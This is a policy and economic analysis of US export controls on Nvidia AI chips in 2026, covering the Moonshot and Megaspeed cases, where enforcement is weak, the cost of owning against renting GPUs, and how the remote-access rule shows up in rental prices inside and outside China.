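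Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and assess its compliance. The company has not said how many GPUs it owns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and set up a board committee on export controls.

### Moonshot

The White House said that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) through a facility in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware. The brief article doesn't identify the facility or give the number of chips, and it is unclear whether anyone has independently confirmed the claim.

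It is also unclear whether any check failed. Renting to Moonshot before November 2026 was probably legal, unless Moonshot was the site's main user and BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 control is right. This would be a clear case of evasion only if someone had bought the chips for Moonshot or lied about their destination.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot was in talks in early November to lease 8,000 or more Blackwell GPUs from at least one European data centre. It wanted them mainly to run its models for users, but it also asked about training. If all were B200s, 8,000 would be 24 times the threshold BIS set a couple of weeks later.

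Moonshot had also signed a $150 million contract to rent B300s in Indonesia from a Southeast Asian neocloud, with operations expected to begin as early as 2027. It dropped the contract after BIS issued the rule, The Information reported on 19 November, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) adds that Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price upfront (about $75 million), compared with a usual 15% ($22.5 million). It is unclear whether Moonshot had paid any of this, or who would bear the loss.

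The deal would almost certainly have needed a licence. At $7.19 per GPU-hour, $150 million pays for about 2,400 B300s for a year or nearly 500 for five years, both well above the limit of 222. The neocloud would also have needed a licence to bring the chips into Indonesia, unless it had an American parent company.

If the report is accurate, the rule stopped a large rental within days. But this was an easy case, because everyone knew Moonshot was Chinese and its contract was for chips that were not yet in use. It is little evidence of whether the same checks would catch a tenant that hid who owned it and rented hardware already installed in a data centre.

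### Where the checks are weakest

Hidden ownership is the most basic weakness. A check of shareholders can miss a lender with a claim on the whole company, as Apex had on Speedmatrix, or a customer that pays for most of the capacity. A careful provider would therefore also ask about loans and large prepayments, but it would need to check the answers against company records, which are more reliable in some countries than in others.

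Each resale gives another buyer a chance to divert the hardware. Singaporean prosecutors have brought 41 charges against an executive whose two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. They allege that his companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal activity by Aperia. The case was still open in November 2026.

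Tracking chips is the main remedy on offer for smuggling. Nvidia has a tracking product called Fleet Intelligence, and the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of controlled chips. The Korea Times reports that this bill and a second one, the AI Overwatch Act, have support from both parties. Location checks should make smuggling harder, but they would not stop a Chinese customer from renting chips that are in a permitted location.

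BIS has limited capacity to check compliance itself. According to Mondaq, it completed 1,840 checks on exported goods and their users across 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 25 per country for all controlled products. Only 54 took place before shipment, when BIS can still stop a sale without having to recover the goods. Officers who visit a data centre can count the racks but need the provider's records to tell who is logged in.

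The agency has had some success against smugglers. The government says prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration (Hindustan Times, *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*). But Megaspeed had been under investigation for roughly two years before BIS listed it, and BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. Lawmakers suspect that politics caused some of the delay, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced how the Commerce Department handled Megaspeed. More inspectors would not help much if officials were reluctant to act on their findings.

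*Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Congress may raise the fines for export violations and that government training and outreach have slowed. Higher fines without more guidance would probably lead sellers to turn away even more lawful customers. Clear instructions for licence applications and a standard set of ownership questions would cost BIS less than inspecting every site, and would give sellers some basis for accepting customers.

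Providers that do not need American chips are largely beyond the reach of this system. Providers that already have all the chips they want are also beyond its reach to some extent, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can threaten them with fines but has no future sale to withhold. Local authorities may not help. Singapore, for example, says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls and is investigating Megaspeed only for breaches of its own laws. In such cases, BIS can threaten countries that tolerate evasion with measures that include new licence requirements and a lower standing under US export controls, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Thailand and Malaysia have reason to take that threat seriously while they want more data centres, but it has much less force against a government that no longer expects to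 get American chips.

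## The cost of leasing against the cost of buying

A company that dislikes the conditions on rented compute may be able to buy its own chips instead. Whether buying is cheaper depends mainly on how busy the company can keep them. A GPU costs its owner nearly as much idle as working, whereas a company that rents on demand pays only while it uses the machine.

### The hourly cost of an owned GPU

A buyer pays for a GPU once and uses it for several years, so the first step is to turn the purchase price into an equal charge for each year. Banks use the same calculation to set the payments on a loan:

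yearly capital charge = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here P is the purchase price, r is the yearly interest rate and n is the useful life in years. The number that multiplies P is the annuity factor. The charge is more than P divided by n because the buyer either pays interest on a loan or ties up money that could have earned a return elsewhere.

If the buyer can sell the GPU for an amount S at the end, the yearly cost falls by:

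yearly resale credit = S × r ÷ ((1 + r)^n − 1)

The owner also pays for power, space in a data centre, repairs and staff. Adding these running costs gives the total yearly cost, C:

C = capital charge − resale credit + running costs

Dividing C by the number of hours the GPU works in a year gives the cost per hour used. A year has 8,760 hours, and owning costs the same as renting when C equals the rental price times the hours used. Therefore:

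break-even utilisation = C ÷ (8,760 × rental price per hour)

Owning is cheaper for a company that uses the GPU for more than this share of the year. If the share is above 100%, renting is cheaper even if the company uses the GPU all year.

### An example with a B300

Suppose a B300 costs $120,000, including its share of the server, and $6,000 a year to run. Suppose also that it lasts four years and has no resale value, and that the buyer pays 10% interest. The annuity factor is 0.3155, so the capital charge is about $37,900 a year. Adding the running cost brings the total annual cost, C, to about $43,900. A GPU in use every hour of the year would therefore cost its owner $5.01 an hour.

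Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The figure comes from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that tracks more than 200 data centre companies. At that price, a full year's rental costs $62,984, so owning, at $43,900 a year, is cheaper above about 70% use. A year earlier, the price was $4.55 an hour, or $39,858 for a full year, so renting was cheaper even at 100% use.

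The rental prices come from a market index, but the costs of owning are assumptions. Nvidia doesn't publish a price list for these chips, and reported server prices differ widely. If each GPU cost $60,000 instead of $120,000, owning would break even at about 40% utilization against the higher rental price and 63% against the lower one. Even at full use, owning is cheaper than renting at $4.55 an hour only if the GPU costs less than about $107,000.

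SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended share prospectus, gives a rough check on the purchase price. It reports capital spending of about $20.4 billion on AI in the fifteen months to March 2026, when the company's two Colossus sites had about one gigawatt of power between them. If each GPU needs two kilowatts, including cooling and its share of other equipment, a gigawatt supports 500,000 GPUs, or about $41,000 each. This is probably too low for a B300, because it leaves out spending before 2025 and any leased equipment, and many of the chips are older models. But it suggests that $120,000 is towards the high end.

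The $6,000 for running costs looks reasonable. A GPU drawing two kilowatts all year uses about $1,750 of electricity at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX built part of Colossus II for $2.7 million per megawatt, roughly a quarter of the industry's usual cost. At the usual cost of around $11 million per megawatt, the building and power equipment for one GPU cost about $22,000, or roughly $2,900 a year over 15 years at 10% interest. That leaves about $1,350 a year for repairs and staff.

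### Useful life and resale value

Depreciation, the loss of value as equipment ages, affects the break-even more than the interest rate does. In the example, the break-even would be 65% at 6% interest and 76% at 15%. The table keeps the interest rate at 10% and varies the useful life and resale value.

| Useful life | Resale value | Owner's cost per hour at full use | Break-even at $7.19 | Break-even at $4.55 |
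|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | None | $6.19 | 86% | Never |
| 3 years | $30,000 | $5.16 | 72% | Never |
| 4 years | None | $5.01 | 70% | Never |
| 4 years | $30,000 | $4.27 | 59% | 94% |
| 5 years | None | $4.30 | 60% | 94% |
| 5 years | $30,000 | $3.74 | 52% | 82% |
| 6 years | None | $3.83 | 53% | 84% |
| 6 years | $30,000 | $3.39 | 47% | 74% |

A GPU's useful life can end before it breaks down. In the example, it costs 68 cents an hour to run, so the owner has a reason to keep it as long as its work is worth more than that. Its useful life may be shorter where power is scarce, because a new chip could make better use of the same electricity and space.

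Recent evidence suggests that four years is not too long. Anthropic has signed five-year equipment leases for tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and presumably expects to use them for that long. The Colossus 1 cluster still earns rent even though many of its chips are H100s and H200s, which are older than the B200 generation.

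Colossus 1 also shows that a chip's value depends on who is using it. Citing a Bloomberg story, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that SpaceX had trouble linking the site to its newer data centres for its own models. The network was ageing, and the site had several generations of chips. SpaceX could earn more by renting the site out than by training on it. For an owner in that position, the option to rent out hardware is much like a resale value.

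An owner can also lower its costs by renting out spare hours. In the four-year example, a company that used its B300s half the time would pay about $10 for each hour of use. Renting out the other half at $4 an hour would cut that to about $6, but the company would then be a provider and might have to check its customers.

### What Anthropic pays SpaceX per GPU

Large rental contracts rarely state an hourly price, but the SpaceX filing gives enough information to estimate one. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus II:

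$1,250,000,000 ÷ 325,000 GPUs ÷ 730 hours = about $5.27 per GPU-hour

The $5.27 figure is an average over several kinds of chip. Colossus 1 alone has H100s, H200s and GB200s, which combine B200-generation GPUs with an ordinary processor, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026). The payment also covers ordinary processors, storage and networking. Anthropic pays for every hour of the month, so an hour of use costs it more than $5.27 if any of the GPUs are idle.

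The price also applies only to the terms disclosed in June. Cape Fear Advisors compared the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) and found that by October the monthly payment had grown to about $3.1 billion at full delivery. That would pay for about 806,000 GPUs at the June price, but it probably covers fewer because newer chips cost more. Neither price is directly comparable with the $5.01 in the B300 example, since an H100 is an older, less powerful chip.

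Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That comes to about $11.46 per GPU-hour, more than twice Anthropic's price and about 50% above the B300 index at the end of October. Google may be getting newer chips, and it may be paying extra for a large cluster at short notice. Prices per GPU-hour are hard to compare without knowing which GPUs they cover and what else is included.

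Morningstar's article claims that SpaceX could earn back its AI investment in under a month, but it appears to count the cost of the buildings and not the chips. Even at $41,000 per GPU, the equipment in the June contract would cost about $13.3 billion, or almost eleven months of Anthropic's payments.

### What the formula leaves out

A buyer has to wait for the chips, a building and enough electricity before it can use any of them. SpaceX puts the industry benchmark for building a new 100-megawatt data centre at about two years, but says it brought the first parts of its own two sites into use in 122 and 91 days. Google's contract gave SpaceX less than four months to supply the GPUs.

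The wait for power may be the hardest part to shorten. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to explain or reform their rules for connecting large users. Anthropic has warned investors that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay its grid connections.

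Delay is expensive for a developer that can't get enough compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and had more demand than it could serve. If another developer earned the same return on a B300 rented at $7.19 an hour, going without the GPU would cost it about $7.77 an hour, net of rent. Owning the GPU and using it constantly would save $2.18 an hour compared with renting, so waiting about three and a half months for it would cancel a year's saving. This estimate overstates the loss if the extra compute would earn less than the average, and most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and training. A developer can also rent while it waits for its own chips, which is a good reason to do both.

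**Borrowing.** The formula includes interest but assumes that the buyer can raise the money. In the example, a thousand B300s would cost $120 million, which the buyer would have to pay long before the chips earned anything. According to Observer's *Elon Musk Projects $1T in SpaceX Revenue After Spending $16B on A.I* (2026), SpaceX invested $15.8 billion in AI in the second quarter of 2026, when its AI business had revenue of $2.56 billion. A smaller company might have to pay a much higher interest rate than SpaceX, or find no lender.

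Buying is also a bet on future rents. The example compares four years of ownership with a rental price that stays at $7.19. If that price instead fell by 20% a year as better chips arrived, the break-even would rise from 70% to about 92%. Rents can also rise. A B300 rented for $4.55 in November 2025, and the price rose by 58%, to $7.19, within a year. At the November rent, the formula showed that owning would never pay. But if rent had then stayed at $7.19 for three more years, the break-even for a B300 bought that November would have been about 78%.

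The formula gives no value to a renter's ability to cancel. Over the full 33 months, Google would pay SpaceX about $276,000 per GPU, more than twice the assumed $120,000 purchase price of a B300. But Google can cancel, and Cape Fear Advisors estimate that it is committed to no more than about $5.5 billion, or $50,000 per GPU. A buyer would have to pay the full $120,000 and sell the chip if its plans changed.

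Tenants normally pay more for a short commitment, because the provider has to find a new customer when they leave. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity because compute was scarce. Elon Musk added that SpaceX had itself asked for the short term. In this market, the right to end the lease may be worth as much to the provider as to the tenant. A company that buys its own machines doesn't face the risk that a provider will want them back.

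Break-even utilisation is useful for on-demand rental, where the tenant pays only for the hours it uses. Under a long-term take-or-pay contract, the tenant pays for idle hours as an owner does, so it should compare the contract price with the owner's hourly cost at full use. In the example, a take-or-pay price of $6 an hour would be more expensive than owning at any level of use.

### Between renting and owning

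Some arrangements separate the commitments for chips from those for the site. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and has other companies house and operate them in dedicated data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Those companies also provide the land and power.

Anthropic's biggest hardware leases involve Broadcom, a US chip company. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), a Reuters report on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, put these lease obligations at about $161.2 billion. Neither side can cancel the leases unless the other defaults. Anthropic is therefore in much the same financial position as if it had bought the chips with a loan. It pays whether or not it uses them, and it loses money if they become outdated before the lease ends.

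The public version of the prospectus listed $125.2 billion of payments under five-year leases, excluding interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which relays a Fortune article. If the two figures describe the same leases and interest accounts for the whole difference, Anthropic is paying roughly 9% or 10% interest a year, close to the rate in the B300 example. But the leases may also have changed between the two versions.

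A lease can also run through a special-purpose company, which investors set up to own one group of assets. The company borrows most of the money, buys the GPUs and leases them to a developer, which avoids the upfront payment. The rent repays the lenders. If the developer stops paying, the lenders can normally claim the GPUs but not the investors' other property. CoreWeave's loans are similar in that its customers' contracts provide the security.

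The rent in such a lease depends on who takes the risk that the chips will lose their value. For a $120,000 GPU leased for five years at 10% interest, the special-purpose company must collect about $31,700 a year, or $3.61 an hour, to recover the full cost. If it expects to sell the GPU for $30,000 afterwards, it can charge about $26,700 a year, or $3.05 an hour, but its investors bear the shortfall if the GPU sells for less. In both cases the developer also pays to house and run the GPU.

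A chip designer such as Nvidia could lease out its own chips in the same way, or invest in the special-purpose company. Either would help a customer that could not borrow enough to buy the chips, but would leave the designer with more of the risk. If the customer failed, it would stop paying rent at a time when it might be hard to find another customer for the returned chips.

One developer can use all these forms together, as Anthropic does. CNA reports that about 80% of the $518 billion in the draft prospectus was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, while Anthropic could largely cancel its SpaceX rental at short notice. Fixed commitments suit the demand a developer is sure of, and cancellable rental can cover the rest.

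### Conditions that apply only to tenants

When a company rents compute, the provider can ask questions, monitor use and close the account. Under the rule BIS proposed in 2024, US providers would have kept checking their foreign customers for as long as those customers had accounts. A company that owns its machines answers the chip seller's questions when it buys them, but has no provider overseeing it afterwards. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, a developer using its own cluster would still have had its duties as a developer, but no separate operator would have assessed its plans. Private terms, such as the harm condition Musk described, also need a provider to enforce them.

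Leasing chips falls somewhere between renting compute and buying chips. A rule for companies that rent out compute might not cover a firm that houses chips someone else has leased. The rule's drafters would have to decide whether the duties fell on the chips' owner, the data centre's operator or both.

Conditions enter the comparison as an addition to the rental price:

break-even utilisation = C ÷ (8,760 × (rental price + hourly cost of the conditions))

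The paperwork for customer checks adds very little to the cost of leasing. BIS estimates that checking a new customer costs $39. Spread over a one-month rental of a single GPU, that is about 5 cents an hour, which would lower the break-even in the B300 example by about half a percentage point. For a tenant with hundreds of GPUs, the effect would be too small to notice.

The conditions would have to cost the tenant about 51 cents an hour, or $4,500 a year, per GPU to lower the break-even from 70% to 65%. The risk of losing access could conceivably cost that much. If a tenant saw a 5% chance each year of its provider cutting it off, the interruption would have to cost about $90,000 per GPU, which is more than a year's rent. A developer that lost a large training run close to a product launch might suffer such a loss, but most other tenants probably wouldn't buy chips merely to avoid the risk.

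Buying is no escape for Chinese companies, because exporters already need a licence to send them advanced chips anywhere in the world.

In Malaysia, the conditions can even favour renting. A local company must wait for BIS to approve its purchase of a few B300s, but it could rent B300s from a Microsoft data centre in the country without waiting for a licence.

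## How conditions pass through to rental prices

The break-even formula for renting and buying adds the full cost of conditions to the rent. In practice, a provider can't always pass the cost of a new requirement on to its tenants, and a requirement to turn some tenants away can lower the rent for the others.

The remote-access rule makes providers spend money on checks, which tends to raise rental prices. Providers also lose some customers, which tends to lower prices because they have to find other renters for those GPUs. A price index shows only the net effect.

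### Who pays for the checks

Suppose a new duty costs every provider 10 cents per GPU-hour. In the first few months, the rent doesn't change and providers earn 10 cents less per GPU-hour. They already own the GPUs, which cost about 68 cents an hour to run in the B300 example, so nobody will switch one off over 10 cents. Tenants therefore compete for the same number of GPU-hours and will pay the same as before.

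Over several years, providers can change how many GPUs they buy. The checks make GPUs a slightly worse investment, so providers buy fewer and capacity grows more slowly than it otherwise would. Tenants bid against each other for the smaller supply until the rent has risen by nearly 10 cents. At that point, GPUs are about as good an investment as they were before the checks, and tenants are paying for the checks through higher rent.

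Economists describe these responses with elasticities. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which providers increase the compute on offer when the price they keep rises by 1%. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which tenants cut their use when the price they pay rises by 1%. If providers compete with each other and the cost is small compared with the rent:

share of the cost that buyers pay = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

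Suppose the duty costs providers c percent of the rent and the rent rises by x percent. Tenants cut their use by x times the demand elasticity. Providers keep c − x percent less than before, so they cut their offer by c − x times the supply elasticity. Tenants can only use what providers offer, so the rent settles where the two cuts are equal. This makes x equal to c times the supply elasticity divided by the sum of the two elasticities. The share of the cost passed on to tenants is therefore near zero while the stock of chips is fixed and near one once providers can expand easily.

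In 2026 the supply of GPUs was close to fixed for months at a time. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and at the time its interim chief executive, told investors that cloud companies were using all the compute Nvidia had supplied (IT之家, *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*). She had an interest in saying so, but delivery times support her claim. In late November, new orders for B300s took 26 to 40 weeks, according to Taiwanese press reports cited in Stan (2026), *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. A provider ordering then would get its GPUs between late May and early September 2027.

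The cost of a duty that applies to only some providers is harder to pass on, even in the long run, because tenants can move to a provider that doesn't have the duty. The covered providers then face very elastic demand. With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 10, they could recover only a sixth of the cost.

Long take-or-pay contracts also delay any change, unless they let the provider add the cost of new laws.

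### When some customers have to leave

Turning customers away would lower rents even if the checks cost nothing. If Chinese companies rented 5% of the world's B300s and had to give them up, providers would have to cut the rent to persuade other tenants to use more. The cut would be large unless other tenants had plenty of extra work they would run at a slightly lower price, or providers could take some GPUs off the market.

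price change for everyone else ≈ −s ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Here s is the share of demand that disappears. The approximation works for small shares. The table applies both formulas to some illustrative elasticities.

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Share of a compliance cost that tenants pay | Rent change if 5% of demand disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0% | −10% |
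| 0 | 1 | 0% | −5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | −3.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | −1.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | −0.5% |

It is unclear whether anyone has measured these elasticities for GPU rental, but whatever their values, the two effects appear at different times. Excluding customers lowers rents most at first, while the chip stock is fixed and compliance costs barely affect rents. After a few years, the exclusion matters much less and tenants pay most of the compliance cost. A new rule of this kind should therefore make renting cheaper at first for the customers who can still rent.

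The share s includes only demand that leaves the market. If a Chinese company replaces one large rental with several small ones below the threshold, its old provider loses a tenant, but total demand on the world market stays the same. If the company turns to data centres inside China, it raises the rent there, and the same formula applies with a plus sign.

### How much a compliance programme adds

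Suppose a provider spends $500,000 a year on staff, software and legal advice to check its customers. If it has 1,000 GPUs and tenants use them 80% of the time, the cost per hour is:

1,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = 7,008,000 GPU-hours

$500,000 ÷ 7,008,000 = about $0.07 per GPU-hour

Seven cents is 1% of the $7.19 rent for a B300. For a provider with 100,000 GPUs, the same programme at the same cost would take about 0.01% of the rent. A provider of that size has more customers to check, but even a programme ten times as expensive would take only 0.1%. The $500,000 programme cost is an assumption, and a fairly high one, since it is more than five times the average cost per firm in BIS's highest estimate for its 2024 proposal.

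A provider pays most of the cost of a compliance programme whether it rents out 900 GPUs or 1,000, so the programme hardly changes the cost of serving one more tenant. It affects rents mainly by causing some small providers to close or not to start. A small provider with a 1% compliance cost also competes with large providers whose cost is close to zero. If a large provider has room to expand, it can take tenants from any rival that charges 1% more, so the small provider will have to absorb most of its compliance cost.

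With a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 1, tenants would pay about 2.4 of the 7 cents. The B300 rent moved by more than 20 times that amount between the end of October and 24 November 2026. A compliance cost this small can't be detected in a rental index, so if the November figures reflect the rule at all, they reflect the exclusion of customers rather than the compliance cost.

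### Rents outside China

Liquid Compute's B300 index, the source of the $7.19 rent, rose from $4.55 to $7.72 in the year to the end of October 2026, then fell 7% by 24 November. Ronit Jain, the company's chief executive, attributed the fall to spare capacity at Asian neoclouds that had counted on Chinese tenants, according to The Business Times. Jain would not name any of the providers, and he benefits from attention to compute prices because he is building an exchange for compute.

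If he is right about the cause of the 7% fall in price, the formula implies that about 7% of B300 demand disappeared if the two elasticities add up to 1, or about 3.5% if they add up to 0.5. Chinese companies may well have accounted for that much. Before the rule, Tom's Hardware reported that Tencent had a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia, and that ByteDance and Alibaba were pursuing similar leases. But without a worldwide count of rented B300s, nobody can calculate what share of demand those deals represent.

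Other prices moved in different directions. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives weekly figures for four chips from an index it doesn't name. Nebius, a neocloud, raised its on-demand prices on 1 October, the month Liquid Compute's index began to fall, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. SpaceX cut its asking prices for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs rented at short notice, according to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*, which cites a SemiAnalysis report of 25 November.

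| Price | Chip | Per GPU-hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Compute index, 24 November | B300 | $7.19 | −7% since end of October |
| Index in EconoTimes, 28 November | B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% in a week |
| Index in EconoTimes, 28 November | B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% in a week |
| Index in EconoTimes, 28 November | H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% in a week |
| Index in EconoTimes, 28 November | H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% in a week |
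| Nebius list price, from 1 October | B300 | $9.50 | +21% |
| SpaceX quotes, late November | Blackwell | $10–12 | −20% to −35% |

The index in EconoTimes gives a B300 price about 50% higher than Liquid Compute's. The two figures may be for different products, since "a B300" can mean a single GPU rented by the hour, a place in a large cluster with fast connections or a one-year contract. Silicon Data (2025), which publishes its own indices, adjusts its figures for connections, cluster size, location and the performance of individual machines. An index without these adjustments can rise or fall when the mix of rentals changes, even if every provider keeps its prices the same.

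Longer comparisons also differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported figures from the data company Ornn showing that the B200's rent rose 120% between January and late October. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reported Silicon Data figures showing a rise only from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. The different end dates explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

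The rise in the B200's rental price is some evidence against the view that the rule drove prices down. BIS applies the same limit to B200s and B300s, and tenants can often use one instead of the other, so a loss of Chinese demand should have lowered both prices. In the EconoTimes figures, the B300's premium over the B200 fell from about 27% to 14% in a week. Chinese companies may have rented mostly B300s abroad, which would explain some difference between the two price changes. EconoTimes suggests another possible reason, that the market expected more B300s to become available.

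The November fall was also small compared with the rise before it. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites Silicon Data figures showing that short-notice rents for the B200 were 28% higher in November than in May. Rents had risen by 22% under 12-month contracts and by 14% under 24-month contracts. One would expect this pattern if tenants and providers thought part of the increase would not last. A temporary shock from the rule would therefore appear mostly in on-demand prices, and a company renting for two years might hardly notice it.

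### Prices inside China

Chinese companies that can't rent abroad have to find compute at home, where smugglers supply the best chips. *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article relaying a South China Morning Post report, cites three resellers who priced a server with eight B300s at around 22 million yuan, or more than $3 million. One reseller said rents for B300s in China had risen by nearly 10% since mid-November. Another had none left to sell or rent.

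Estimates put the server's price in China at about two and a half to six times the American price, a range that is wide partly because the American price is also uncertain. Freedom Bunker gives $770,000 to $1.2 million for a similar server in the United States, while Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* gives about $550,000. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found offers of up to $3.4 million in China. A tenant elsewhere could rent eight B300s continuously for about six years for the price of one server in Shenzhen.

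Most of the increase came before the rule. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report published by The Standard in April, tracked the price rise from late 2025. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by 财经杂志 (Caijing), collected asking prices until 10 October.

| Date | Asking price in China for a server with eight B300s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan | The Standard |
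| April 2026 | 5.5 to 7 million yuan | 财经杂志, The Standard |
| June 2026 | Above 8 million yuan | Freedom Bunker |
| September 2026 | Above 15 million yuan | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | Above 17 million yuan | 财经杂志 |
| October 2026 | About 18.5 million yuan | IT之家 |
| Late November 2026 | About 22 million yuan | Freedom Bunker |

About four-fifths of the rise from 4 to 22 million yuan had happened by October. In early December, the resellers said the price had held near 22 million for a few weeks, so it may have reached that level before BIS released the rule on 15 November.

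These are asking prices in a market full of middlemen who have no hardware of their own. One middleman whom 财经杂志 followed spent two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen without completing a deal. At one point he waited with forty or fifty other middlemen outside a hotel where a server owner was said to be staying. Actual buyers may have paid less than the quoted prices, or there may have been too few of them to establish a price.

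Rents for older chips had been climbing too. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* reports that in early October the owner of 64 H200 servers in north-west China asked for 132,000 yuan a month per server on a five-year contract, the first such offer above 130,000. On the same day, the lowest rent for an A100 server around Shanghai rose by 8.6%. Compared with these prices, a rise of nearly 10% in two weeks is unremarkable, and that figure comes from only one reseller.

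The H200 offer costs about 23 yuan ($3.43) per GPU-hour. That is half the $6.88 reported by EconoTimes, though a five-year contract should be cheaper than a short rental. An export ban doesn't necessarily make every rental in China more expensive than one abroad. The shortage is clearest for B300s.

### What Moonshot had to pay

Providers can also charge risky customers more. CNBC, citing one source, reported a proposal that Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese company would. Tom's Hardware, which relayed CNBC's report on 9 November, wrote that neoclouds and their lenders were already allowing for a possible ban.

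It isn't clear whether "more upfront" means a higher price or the same price paid earlier. A higher price would be a large premium. A provider that charges 30% extra breaks even if it expects to lose 23% of the contract's rent to a ban, and one that charges 50% extra breaks even if it expects to lose a third. Those expectations are pessimistic for a market where other tenants were waiting for GPUs.

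Paying earlier costs much less. In its abandoned Indonesian deal, Moonshot agreed to pay about $52.5 million more in advance than is usual. If the contract had lasted a year, Moonshot would have paid that sum six months early on average, which would have cost about $2.6 million at 10% interest. That would have added less than 2% to the price, although Moonshot would also have risked losing the money if the provider had to cut off its access.

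Either way, regulation affected what a Chinese tenant paid before the rule existed, so a comparison of prices just before and just after 15 November would miss the effect.

### How much of this the rule explains

The fall in Liquid Compute's index started in October, and BIS released the rule only nine days before the $7.19 reading. The published figures are for the end of October and 24 November, so it is hard to judge how much of the 7% fall came in those nine days.

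Few existing tenants had to leave in that time, because the 90-day deadline for licences was still months away. Any early effect must have come from new contracts that providers or tenants abandoned, as in Moonshot's case, or from providers that cut prices because they expected to lose tenants later. Both are plausible. Owners were also putting used B300s up for sale, and one reseller blamed the rule for that surge (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*).

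GPU rental prices also move a lot without new rules. Ornn's figures, cited in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), put H100 and B200 rents about 23% below their January level at one point in the first quarter. The H200's rent jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter, and then rose again. Given these swings, a 7% fall over three or four weeks needs no special explanation.

SpaceX cut its price by much more than 7%, and it had a reason unrelated to Chinese tenants. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic might not renew a contract for about 50,000 H200s, although Elon Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably keep renting. SpaceX was also offering capacity for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, which gives customers who can wait a few months less reason to pay $7.72 now. Some of the pressure on SpaceX may have come from Asian providers looking for American customers,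 so the rule could partly explain this cut too.

Nvidia reportedly imposed its own limits on Chinese tenants in the summer, which further complicates the timing because some Chinese demand for rented GPUs had probably disappeared by November. Nvidia's halt to server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries became public on 26 November, too late to explain the $7.19 reading. The halt would in any case tend to raise rents in those countries by limiting new supply.

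The direction of the November prices fits the exclusion of customers, because B300 rents fell outside China and reportedly rose inside it. Compliance costs would have raised rents outside China too. It is therefore reasonable to think the rule had some effect, but the evidence is not enough to estimate its size, and the 7% fall does not measure it.

### A comparison that could isolate the effect

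To separate the rule from everything else, a researcher would need prices it affected strongly and similar prices it hardly affected. A natural choice is the same chip on the same kind of contract in Southeast Asia and in the United States, before and after 15 November:

effect of the rule ≈ change in Southeast Asia − change in the United States

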